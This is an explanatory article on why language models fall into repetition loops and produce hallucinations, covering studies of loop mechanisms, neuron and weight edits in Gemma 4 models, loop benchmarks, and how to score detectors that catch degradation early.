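# Detecting loops and hallucinations in language models before they reach the output

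## What is a degraded state, and what does it mean to catch it early?

Language models produce text one small piece at a time, and a response that begins well can go wrong partway through. It may start to repeat itself, become garbled, or describe things that do not exist. Detectors are programs that monitor the response, or the computation behind it, for these failures. Some can only judge a finished response. Others run during generation, and a few aim to warn of a failure before it begins, in time to stop or redirect the model.

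A failure of a small model shows what such a detector has to catch. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B to list the 88 modern constellations in alphabetical order. E2B is the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 5 billion parameters, of which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) counts 2.3 billion as "effective". The first 47 entries, ending with Virgo, were mostly right. Every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans, though the numbering stayed correct. Seven of eight runs with different random seeds collapsed onto a repeated entry in this way. Volans is a real constellation that follows Virgo in the alphabet, so it was a sensible continuation at entry 48, and the repetition began at entry 49. But Virgo is 86th of the 88, so the list had already skipped about forty names, and only two names remained for the last 41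 entries.

### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce the next token, the model turns the text so far into vectors (lists of numbers, one list per token) and passes them through a stack of layers, 35 in E2B. Each layer adjusts the vectors, and the values after a given layer are called that layer's activations, or hidden states. The model uses the last layer's vector at the newest position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Ordinary generation has no step for removing a token. Once the model has written ten entries of Volans, all ten are part of the input it uses to compute the eleventh.

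The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token and easily becomes repetitive. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had a small research model from the Pythia family continue them greedily; 82% of the continuations became repetitive. The usual alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Each token's score is first divided by a setting called temperature, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 1, the better one gets a probability of 0.88 at temperature 0.5, 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2. Lazaridis and colleagues ran E2B at 0.7, and the list collapsed even though every entry was drawn with some randomness. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang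 and colleagues (2026) likewise found that more randomness made loops rarer but didn't eliminate them; loops of digits in long calculations persisted even at temperature 1.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and so how much chance can affect the next token: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all tokens. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Duan and colleagues saw entropy fall toward zero as loops set in. Lazaridis and colleagues measured a probability of 0.99997 for the fragment "Scor" in another E2B loop on the constellation prompt, one that repeated Scorpius. At that probability, random sampling almost always picks the same token as greedy decoding. Low entropy is not a fault in itself, though. A model can be just as certain of the second half of a familiar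 name, so a detector built on entropy has to distinguish the two cases.

Output-level detectors use only the emitted text and the token probabilities. Other detectors read the activations, most often through a linear probe, which is a very small classifier. The probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the vector is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.4, −1) and the constant is −0.2. The sum is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. If the activations at a later token are (3, 1, −0.5), the sum is 3.1 and the score is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe flags only the later token.

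Real vectors have thousands of entries, so researchers train the weights instead of setting them by hand. They label tokens as healthy or failing, then run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups. A probe that succeeds on new responses shows that the activations carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses it.

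### The kinds of failure

"Degraded state" is a working label for a condition during generation in which further output is likely to be repetitive, incoherent or invented. The label covers failures that look quite different in the text.

In a verbatim loop, the same sequence of tokens repeats exactly. Mahaut and Franzon define it by its period n, meaning that from some position onward, every token equals the token n places later. The larger Gemma 4 models sometimes did this when asked for the episodes of *The Wire*, repeating a fragment such as "S1E6: The Detail ... no." until they hit the length limit. The Volans list has no exact period because the number at the start of each line keeps changing. It is a soft loop, in which the content repeats although the surface form changes. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore use two rules in their detector. It looks for a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens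 that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the text, and separately for four consecutive lines that are identical once it strips list markers and ignores capitalization and spacing.

Both rules can miss a reasoning loop. Many recent models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the chain may keep returning to the same unsettled step in new words. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model could use thousands of tokens on a single episode title, interspersed with remarks such as "Let me start over". In 48 long runs of the 26-billion-parameter model on difficult lists, Lazaridis and colleagues counted 17 verbatim loops and another 17 runs that used up their token budget on self-correction without settling into a fixed phrase. A search for repeated strings would have missed half of those failures. Duan and colleagues, who study loops in reasoning models, found that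 the sentences start to repeat in meaning before they repeat in wording. They treat this as a different failure from plain repetition because each pass through the argument supplies the premise for the next.

When Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop loops with a repetition penalty, the obvious remedy, incoherent text and invented structure appeared together. The penalty lowers the score of every token that the text already contains. With the penalty at 1.30, the Gemma 4 model E4B ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at a long Rust program, and at least 20 of those 22 contained made-up names or code that could not compile. One used `writable!`, which is not a Rust macro, a few lines after the real `writeln!`. The penalty had probably pushed the correct name's score below that of a close alternative the text had not yet used, although nobody measured the scores. The same effect seems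 to have turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". At a penalty of 1.15, all 30 programs were sound, and the 31-billion-parameter model produced clean code at every setting.

An invented structure is a made-up formal item, such as a function, parameter, tool, package or citation. A compiler or a catalogue can often expose it. A hallucinated fact is harder to spot. If a model's list of European Union members says Croatia joined in 2011 (it joined in 2013), the line is fluent and nothing repeats, so a reader needs an outside source to notice the error. One output can also combine different kinds of failure. In a list of constellations from an edited version of E2B, entry 69 was "Volans Australis Septentrionalis Meridionalis" followed by a long run of "Minor", which is both a nonexistent constellation and a loop.

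There is little reason to expect a single internal cause for degraded states, because even plain repetition seems to have more than one. Mahaut and Franzon collected cases in which a Pythia model fell into a loop on its own. For each case, they built a second prompt that already contained the repeated sequence twice, so that the model went on copying it. The looping output was identical in both conditions, token for token, but the model computed it differently. In the early cycles, it gave the spontaneous loop a high probability and the copied one a much lower probability. The attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) involved in the two loops overlapped only partly, and one head that strongly promoted the spontaneous loop worked against the copied one. Because the models were small and had no instruction training, and the copying condition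 was artificial, the experiment shows that separate mechanisms can exist but not how often each occurs in everyday use.

Lazaridis and colleagues, who suppressed loops by editing a few of the models' weights, found no universal loop circuit either. Loops and hallucinations may still share a trigger. Mahaut and Franzon cite work by Ivgi and colleagues that treats both as fallbacks of a model that is uncertain about the next token. But even with a shared trigger, the model could be in different states once each failure is under way, so a detector that works on loops has to be tested separately on hallucinations.

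### Before, during and after the onset

Many of these failures have an identifiable first token, the onset. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks, and its PREWARN protocol scores alarms by their timing. Response classification evaluates the whole text after the model has finished it. Failure detection must identify a failure after its onset, and early warning must raise the alarm before the onset.

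A hypothetical 1,000-token response is healthy until token 600, then loops to the end. Three detectors each raise one alarm.

| First alarm at token | Distance from the onset | Task accomplished | Looping tokens that an immediate stop would avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 150 before | early warning | all 401 |
| 620 | 20 after | failure detection | 380 |
| 1,000 | 400 after | response classification | none |

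All three alarms correctly flag the response as degraded, but their timing determines what a system can do for the user. After the alarm at token 1,000, it can only discard the response and start again. After the alarm at token 620, it can cut the text back to the last healthy sentence and continue from there. The alarm at token 450 comes 150 tokens before the onset, which leaves time to steer the model before anything has gone wrong. It is also the hardest to trust, because the text is still fine at that point and a reader could not confirm the alarm. It could also be due to chance, since 599 of the 1,000 positions lie before the onset and a detector that fired once at random would land there about 60% of the time. Early alarms are evidence that a detector can predict degradation only if they occur more often than chance would produce them.

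The verdict also depends on where researchers place the onset, and they disagree. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the first loop, when nothing has yet repeated. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, place it where the repeated sequence appears for the second time. If the looping phrase in the imagined response is 40 tokens long, this later convention moves the onset to token 640, and the alarm at token 620 becomes an early warning without any change to the detector. In the constellation list, the onset would be entry 48, which was correct in itself, under the first convention and entry 49 under the second. Lead times from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and De Negri and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations of their own results. They also count a response as degenerate only if the loop runs until the token budget is gone,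 so a Volans list that stops at 88 would count as healthy.

A loop may go on for thousands of tokens, so an alarm shortly after it starts still prevents most of the waste. A hallucination can be as short as one token, such as a false year. An alarm right after it can prompt a correction, but a user reading the text as it appears has already seen the claim.

### How to score a detector

A detector usually assigns a score, and a threshold turns the score into an alarm. Lazaridis and colleagues compared their two-rule detector with human readers on 81 outputs. The readers judged 44 outputs repetitive and 37 not. The detector flagged 41, of which 36 were repetitive. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 36 of 41, or 88%. Recall is the share of failures that raise an alarm, here 36 of 44, or 82%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy outputs that raise an alarm, here 5 of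 37, or 14%.

More than half of that sample was repetitive, but failures are much rarer in ordinary use. In De Negri and colleagues' data, about 3% of the responses from Apertus-8B-Instruct, an open model, degenerated. At that rate, 1,000 responses would include 30 failures. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would raise about 25 correct alarms and 131 false ones, so its precision would drop from 88% to about 16%. The real figure might well be better, because the audit deliberately included many lists and other awkward cases, and most of the false alarms came from one quirk in the handling of empty lines. Still, a detector whose false-alarm rate looks modest in a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms once deployed. Accuracy can make even a useless detector look good, because one that never raised an alarm would be right on 97% of the same 1,000 responses.

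All these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing response scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. If two failing responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failing response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the same scores, a threshold of 0.8 would catch one of the two failures with no false alarms, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch both with one false alarm.

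AUROC computed on whole responses does not measure how early a detector raises its alarm. De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that checks only whether a response has reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Every degenerate response in their data reached the limit and almost no healthy one did, so the rule scored an AUROC of about 0.999 on each of the three models they studied, even though it always raises its alarm at the last token.

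## Why do models fall into loops, and what changes inside them?

A model's output becomes part of its input, so writing a sentence changes the odds that the model will write it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this change in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022).

### Each repetition makes the next more likely

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model usually gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. To see how far the effect goes, they pasted a sentence into the input 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. Their model was a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text.

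They calculated three quantities for each copy:

- TP, the average token probability, is the mean probability of the tokens in that copy.
- IP is the share of tokens whose probability is higher than it was in the first copy.
- WR, the winner rate, is the share of tokens that have risen in this way and are also the most probable choice, so that greedy decoding would select them.

Suppose the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.60 in the first copy, and 0.20, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 in the second. TP rises from 0.19 to 0.51. Three of the four tokens become more likely, so IP is 0.75. If another word has a higher probability than the first token's 0.20, only the second and third tokens are winners, so WR is 0.5.

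In the experiment, IP was above 90% after a single repetition for all three kinds of text, even the random strings. All three measures kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that had a high probability to begin with, which is the kind greedy decoding produces.

A made-up sentence of ten tokens shows how this makes a loop hard to leave. If each token has a probability of 0.5, random sampling reproduces the whole sentence about once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of another full copy is 35% at 0.9 per token, 90% at 0.99, and 99% at 0.999. A modest rise in each token's probability can therefore make repetition nearly certain, and every new copy raises the probabilities further.

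Models have few examples of such repetition to learn from, since consecutive identical sentences make up only 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus. Xu and colleagues suspect that models learn a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words last time, which is useful for names and set phrases. They did not test that explanation directly, but they did test whether weakening the feedback reduces repetition. They trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences, with the objective −log(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|), where Pₙ is a token's probability in the nth copy. With λ at 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy gets a target of 0.4 in the next. The retrained model repeated itself less when it wrote freely, and it predicted ordinary text as well as before.

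Mahaut and Franzon found the same rise in the Pythia models, both in loops that arose spontaneously and in loops they created by pasting in copies. So the feedback seems general. It explains why a loop continues, but not why a model partway through a maths problem first returns to an earlier sentence.

### Why reasoning models return to the same step

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times. A looser rule of ten appearances of a 10-gram would have raised the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases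 they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the solution needed repeatedly.

Every model looped at temperature 0, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more. Among the versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, the rate at temperature 0 was 76% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 49% for the 7-billion one and 37% for the 32-billion one. Training a small "student" model on text from a larger "teacher" is called distillation. In another distilled family, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and OpenThinker3-7B in 10%, while their teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping.

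Looping also depended on problem difficulty. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more often on easier problems, apparently because they often found the answer and then kept repeating remarks such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". They found the answer more often on easy problems.

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways, so Pipis and colleagues also built a small artificial task where they could isolate the causes of looping, and they propose two.

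The first cause is a correct step that is hard to learn. At some point in a proof, the training examples might continue with the correct next step 70% of the time and with a restatement of something already known 30% of the time. The restatement is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every proof. The correct step differs from proof to proof, and a weak model may be unable to tell which of n candidates fits. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to what comes next. If it can't distinguish the candidates, the best it can do is match their overall frequencies, giving probability p to the restatement and (1 − p)/n to each candidate step. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the restatement gets 0.30 and each candidate gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, even though the correct step was more common in the training examples. Restating a fact doesn't advance the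 proof, so the model faces the same choice again with much the same probabilities.

Pipis and colleagues call this pattern of probabilities risk aversion. They tested it with an 85-million-parameter transformer that had to find its way through a graph. A start node leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the training walks, each move goes toward the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The model learned every move except the choice of branch, which requires looking several steps ahead. Under greedy decoding, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. With shorter branches, the model learned the right choice and the loops almost disappeared.

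Raising the temperature helped only in part. When the training walks also included some wrong turns, so that the model could learn to try other branches, it reached the goal in about 72% of attempts at temperature 1. Its walks averaged 67 tokens, however, and a perfect learner would have needed 25. The randomness got the model out of the loop but left the faulty probabilities as they were. (These figures come from a corrected version of the study. An error in how the first version handled padding, the filler that brings training examples to equal length, had affected the artificial task but not the tests on real models.)

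The second cause is a small error that persists. In another version of the task, the training walks chose among the five branches at random and went back to the start after a wrong one, so there was nothing hard to learn. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the same branch ranked first at 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, compared with 20% by chance. Greedy decoding therefore entered its most-visited branch almost 12 times on average, and the model solved only 44% of the cases. The errors would have done little harm if they had changed from one visit to the next. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same at 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the persistence can't come only from the model copying its own earlier moves.

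Here, raising the temperature above zero almost completely fixed the problem. Accuracy rose to about 99% at every positive temperature tested, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited branches also worked, and the model then revisited no branches under greedy decoding.

Both patterns appear in the reasoning of OpenThinker3-1.5B. On an AIME problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, the model kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a useful insight into the problem, compared with 1 of the student's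 50. Whether a loop followed the same text therefore depended on the model. On another problem, which asks for eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the student repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. Two traces are too few to tell how often each cause operates in real models, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that other forces probably contribute.

They also reproduced the feedback that Xu and colleagues had measured, even when only one training example in 1,000 was a walk that only looped. The model behaved almost normally at first, but once it had gone around the loop a few times, the probability of returning to the start climbed toward 1.

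### Loop rates on tasks that provoke them

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems for provoking loops. GPT-5 wrote 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's iteration (a method that improves an approximate answer step by step). The other four are the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning and logical paradoxes. The instructions require the tested model to present every step and omit nothing, which makes long, monotonous answers more likely.

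The table gives the share of LoopBench problems on which each of the selected models looped. A numerical loop repeats digits, and a statement loop repeats sentences.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
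| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Ordinary difficulty had much less effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but on only 6.7% of the 2025 AIME problems. Pipis and colleagues had reported 49% for the same model on AIME problems, but they used greedy decoding and a different definition of a loop. A loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the decoding settings and how a loop was defined. The commercial models in the table date from 2025 and have successors, so their rates may not hold for current systems.

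Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, and conclude that limited capacity isn't the cause. This contradicts Pipis and colleagues, but the data in the table resolve some of the conflict. In the Qwen3 family, larger models produce fewer statement loops but more numerical loops, so the total hardly changes with size. Contest problems solved in words probably provoke mostly statement loops. Among the distilled Qwen models, the total does fall with size. Distillation doesn't always lead to more looping, since DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is distilled but loops about half as often as Qwen3-8B. That is compatible with the idea that errors in learning cause loops, because one student model can learn its teacher's behaviour better than another.

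The two kinds of loop also start differently. Numerical loops occur in models with and without reasoning training, typically when a long decimal expansion fills the recent text with a repeating group of digits. Repetition alone doesn't prove a failure, because a correct answer can also repeat, as in 1/3 = 0.333... Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. Duan and colleagues compared 50 responses that looped with 50 that did not, and counted words such as "But" and "Wait" at the start of sentences, where the model's probabilities are spread widely. These words, and the attention the model gave to them, peaked just before the verbatim repetition began. Duan and colleagues treat the peak as a driver of the loop, but they only observed it, and a model that is failing to settle a step in its reasoning would produce many such words whether or not they cause the loop.

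### The state of the model during a loop

Once the wording repeats, the internal changes are large and abrupt. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the fall in entropy coincided with a jump in the highest token score. Duan and colleagues also compared the activation vectors at the same word in successive cycles, for example at each "But" that opened a paragraph. After several cycles, the cosine similarity between these vectors approached 1 across the layers, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction, and the distance between them shrank to almost zero.

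Some of the similarity between a model's activations during a loop is expected, because activations depend only on the input, and the recent input is a series of identical passages. So the similarity is a good sign that a loop is under way, but it isn't evidence of what caused the loop. Duan and colleagues used the difference between looping and normal activations to train a classifier and a method for forecasting loops.

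Activations also change before the wording repeats. For each looping response, Duan and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over every sentence, then sorted the sentences into 200 groups by how similar their averages were. The sequence of groups began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording, which is their evidence that a statement loop repeats in meaning before it repeats in wording. They formed the groups from the finished response, including the loop, so this analysis could not run while the model is writing.

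To explain why loops persist, Duan and colleagues examined attention. Each attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the preceding text. Most of the weight went to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, defined as the last 128, so the weights form a V when plotted against position. The first few tokens are known as attention sinks because they attract a large share of the weight whatever they contain. Recent text is normally useful context, but in a loop it contains only copies, and the share of attention on the repeated text grows with each cycle. This fits the feedback that Xu and colleagues measured, but Duan and colleagues did not test whether blocking this attention would stop the loop.

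### Neurons, heads and features linked to repetition

Other researchers have changed neurons' activations during generation to test whether those neurons contribute to loops or are only active during them. Each transformer layer contains, in addition to its attention heads, a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) with thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the incoming vector. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the product to the network's output.

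In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui took 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models of 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they measured how much its average activation rose from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. The activation of a few neurons rose far more than that of the rest, and it kept rising as the repetition went on. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers.

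To test whether this correlation was causal, Hiraoka and Inui set the activations of these neurons to zero from the point where new texts began to repeat. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and switching off random neurons had less effect. They also added 1 to the neurons' activations in texts that had not been repeating, which made many of them repetitive. Doing the same to random neurons produced fewer loops, but still many, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model at all. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. The neurons contribute to repetition, but Hiraoka and Inui estimate that they account for only about 30% of it.

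Induction heads are an older candidate cause. These attention heads perform the simplest form of the copying shortcut by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to whatever followed it. In "a b c a b", they would attend to "c". Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers that hold induction heads with those that hold repetition neurons. The layers partly matched in Gemma-2B but not in Pythia or Llama, and the comparison is only correlational. According to Lazaridis and colleagues, a follow-up by Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that switching off components chosen by depth reduced repetition while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

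A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most i. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable thing. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for features that produce repetition in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

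Yao and colleagues first used inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" to calculate how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most. In those layers, they amplified one feature at a time to 1.5 to 2 times its original strength and scored the generated text for repeated words. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if it pushed the score above a threshold. This search finds features that can cause repetition when amplified, but they may not be the ones at work in a natural loop. Switching the features off is a better test of that, and Yao and colleagues report that it reduced repetition without harming the models' performance.

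A model asked to write the same word indefinitely may drift into unrelated text. According to Lazaridis and colleagues, Yona and colleagues (2025) traced this divergence to the circuit behind attention sinks and corrected it by altering selected activations, so this evidence also comes from an intervention. Long repetition can therefore push a model off task as well as lock it into a loop.

### Editing loops out of Gemma 4

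Lazaridis and colleagues went further and changed the weights permanently, so that the edited model needs no monitoring. They recorded one looping response per model and switched off each layer's attention or feed-forward part in turn to see where the loop's next token got its probability. Within a promising layer, they gave every neuron n a score:

Δₙ = −Σ aₙ(p) · ∂ log P(t)/∂aₙ(p), summed over positions p

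Here aₙ(p) is the neuron's activation at position p, t is the token that continues the loop, and the derivative is the rate at which the token's log-probability rises with the activation. The score estimates how the log-probability would change if the neuron's output were zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at the only position that matters, and the derivative there is 0.3. Its score is −0.6, so removing it should multiply the loop token's probability by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Negative scores mark neurons that promote the loop. Lazaridis and colleagues used the scores only to find candidates, and chose the final edits by generating complete responses.

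In E2B, the model that produced the Volans list, zeroing the three neurons in layer 10 that most promoted the loop cut loops from 13 to 4 in 128 responses. The remaining four settled on different constellations, so other neurons could evidently sustain the failure. Reversing the sign of a single neuron, so that it opposed the loop, eliminated all 13. The paper's title refers to this result, but Lazaridis and colleagues had used the same prompts and random seeds to choose the edit. On new seeds and reworded or new prompts, the one-neuron edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses, fixing five and causing three new ones. A milder reversal combined with amplifying a second neuron, in layer 12, did better, and they selected this edit for E2B.

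Among the other models, zeroing three of 430,080 neurons was enough for E4B, while the 31-billion-parameter model required zeroing 1,062. The 26-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 128 alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through a few of them. Lazaridis and colleagues disabled three blocks, out of 3,840, that this model used much more often during a loop than before it.

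They then froze the edits and tested them on six prompts, four of which were paraphrases of the original triggers. The tests used eight new seeds and were run with thinking (the written chain of thought) switched on and off. As a control, they made five random edits to each model, of the same size and kind and in the same layers as the frozen edits.

| Model | Selected edit | Loops in 96 new responses | Comparison with five random edits |
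|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | one neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 → 1 | fewer loops than all five without thinking, but not with it |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 18 → 2 | fewer loops than all five in both modes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 13 → 3 | fewer loops than all five with thinking; without it there were no loops to remove |
| 26B | 3 expert blocks disabled | 9 → 6 | no clear difference |

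Altogether, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses. The evidence is strongest for E4B, which had no loops with thinking off after the selected edit, while the random edits left loops in 15% to 21% of responses. For the 26-billion-parameter model, disabling three random blocks may be about as effective as the selected edit. All the loops in this test occurred on the four paraphrases, and the two entirely new prompts caused none even before the edits. Responses to the same prompt also resemble each other, so the 384 responses amount to fewer than 384 independent tests. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for this, the overall reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0, and they could not rule out an effect of zero for any single model.

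The edits caused no statistically detectable loss of general ability on standard benchmarks, but fewer loops did not always lead to better answers. With thinking on, the edited E2B model finished 33 of 48 responses on its own, down from 44 before the edit, and listed about 13 fewer distinct items per response.

Editing 100 neurons also reduced loops in Qwen3.5-4B, which is from a different model family. In 400 responses, the number of loops fell from 74 to 42 by the researchers' own detector and from 181 to 104 by a second one. For comparison, Lazaridis and colleagues trained the same model on examples that favoured leaving a loop at the point where it began. This removed every detected loop, but 113 of the 181 responses originally classed as loops by the second detector still ran until they hit the length limit.

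### Is there one loop signal to read?

The Gemma 4 results suggest that different loops are driven by different components, so monitoring the same few may not be enough to detect them all. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their scoring on six looping responses each from E4B and the 31-billion-parameter model, then compared the resulting neuron rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between loops on the same prompt averaged 0.06 for E4B and 0.12 for the larger model, and the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% and 20%, respectively. The layer that appeared most important in these responses never matched the layer of the selected edit.

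Different prompts seem to lead to different loops in the same layer. When asked for the episodes of *Firefly*, the 31-billion-parameter model tended to repeat "The Message", and for *The Wire*, "The Detail". Zeroing only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 responses, compared with 13 originally. Zeroing 1,000 neurons from one prompt's ranking and 100 from the other's left none.

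Mahaut and Franzon's comparison of spontaneous and copied loops suggests where a signal common to both might still exist. They estimated whether each attention head in Pythia-1.4B favoured the token that continued the loop or the most likely alternative. One head was active only in the copied loops. In the spontaneous loops, nearly all heads weakly favoured continuing, while in the copied ones most were neutral and some opposed repetition more strongly with every cycle. But two heads promoted both kinds of loop. In the spontaneous loops, their effect peaked only at the second cycle, when the text contained enough copies for ordinary copying to begin. This would make sense if different mechanisms can start a loop but partly overlap once the text is repetitive. Mahaut and Franzon inferred the heads' roles from their outputs and did not switch any off, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

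A detector can still be useful when neuron rankings are unstable. A linear probe adds up thousands of values, so it can recognise a common pattern even if the neurons that contribute most differ from loop to loop. The fall in entropy and the growing similarity between cycles don't depend on particular neurons, but they accompany repeated text, so they are much better suited to recognising a loop than to predicting one.

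They may also miss reasoning loops that never settle into a fixed phrase. In long responses from the two larger Gemma models, the edits mostly replaced verbatim loops with this endless self-correction. Lazaridis and colleagues tried to suppress it in the 26-billion-parameter model by disabling blocks associated with it. The late verbatim loops disappeared, but the model began to fail on prompts it had handled well before. The same blocks probably help with useful checking, so a detector that relied on them could raise false alarms when a model reconsidered a step for good reason.

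## How well do detectors that read only the output work?

Loops are visible in the text, so the simplest detectors check only what the model has written. These checks take almost no compute and work on any model, including commercial ones whose activations outsiders cannot read. Other detectors also use the token probabilities.

### Measuring repetition in the text

The phrase "let me check again", written three times in a row, shows how the main methods work. If each word is one token, the string has 12 tokens and repeats every four tokens.

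An n-gram rule counts how often the latest n tokens have appeared so far. With n = 3, "let me check" first ends at token 3 and ends again at token 7, so a rule that requires two occurrences triggers at token 7, and one that requires three triggers at token 11. In general, the kth occurrence ends at token n + (k − 1)p of a loop with a p-token cycle, so rules that require long n-grams or many occurrences are slow. Pipis and colleagues require a 30-gram to appear 20 times, which a loop with a 40-token cycle does only at its 790th token. They used this criterion to label finished responses, where the delay does no harm.

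De Negri and colleagues credit two other measures to Welleck and colleagues (2020). The first, seq-rep-n, is the share of n-grams that duplicate an earlier one:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

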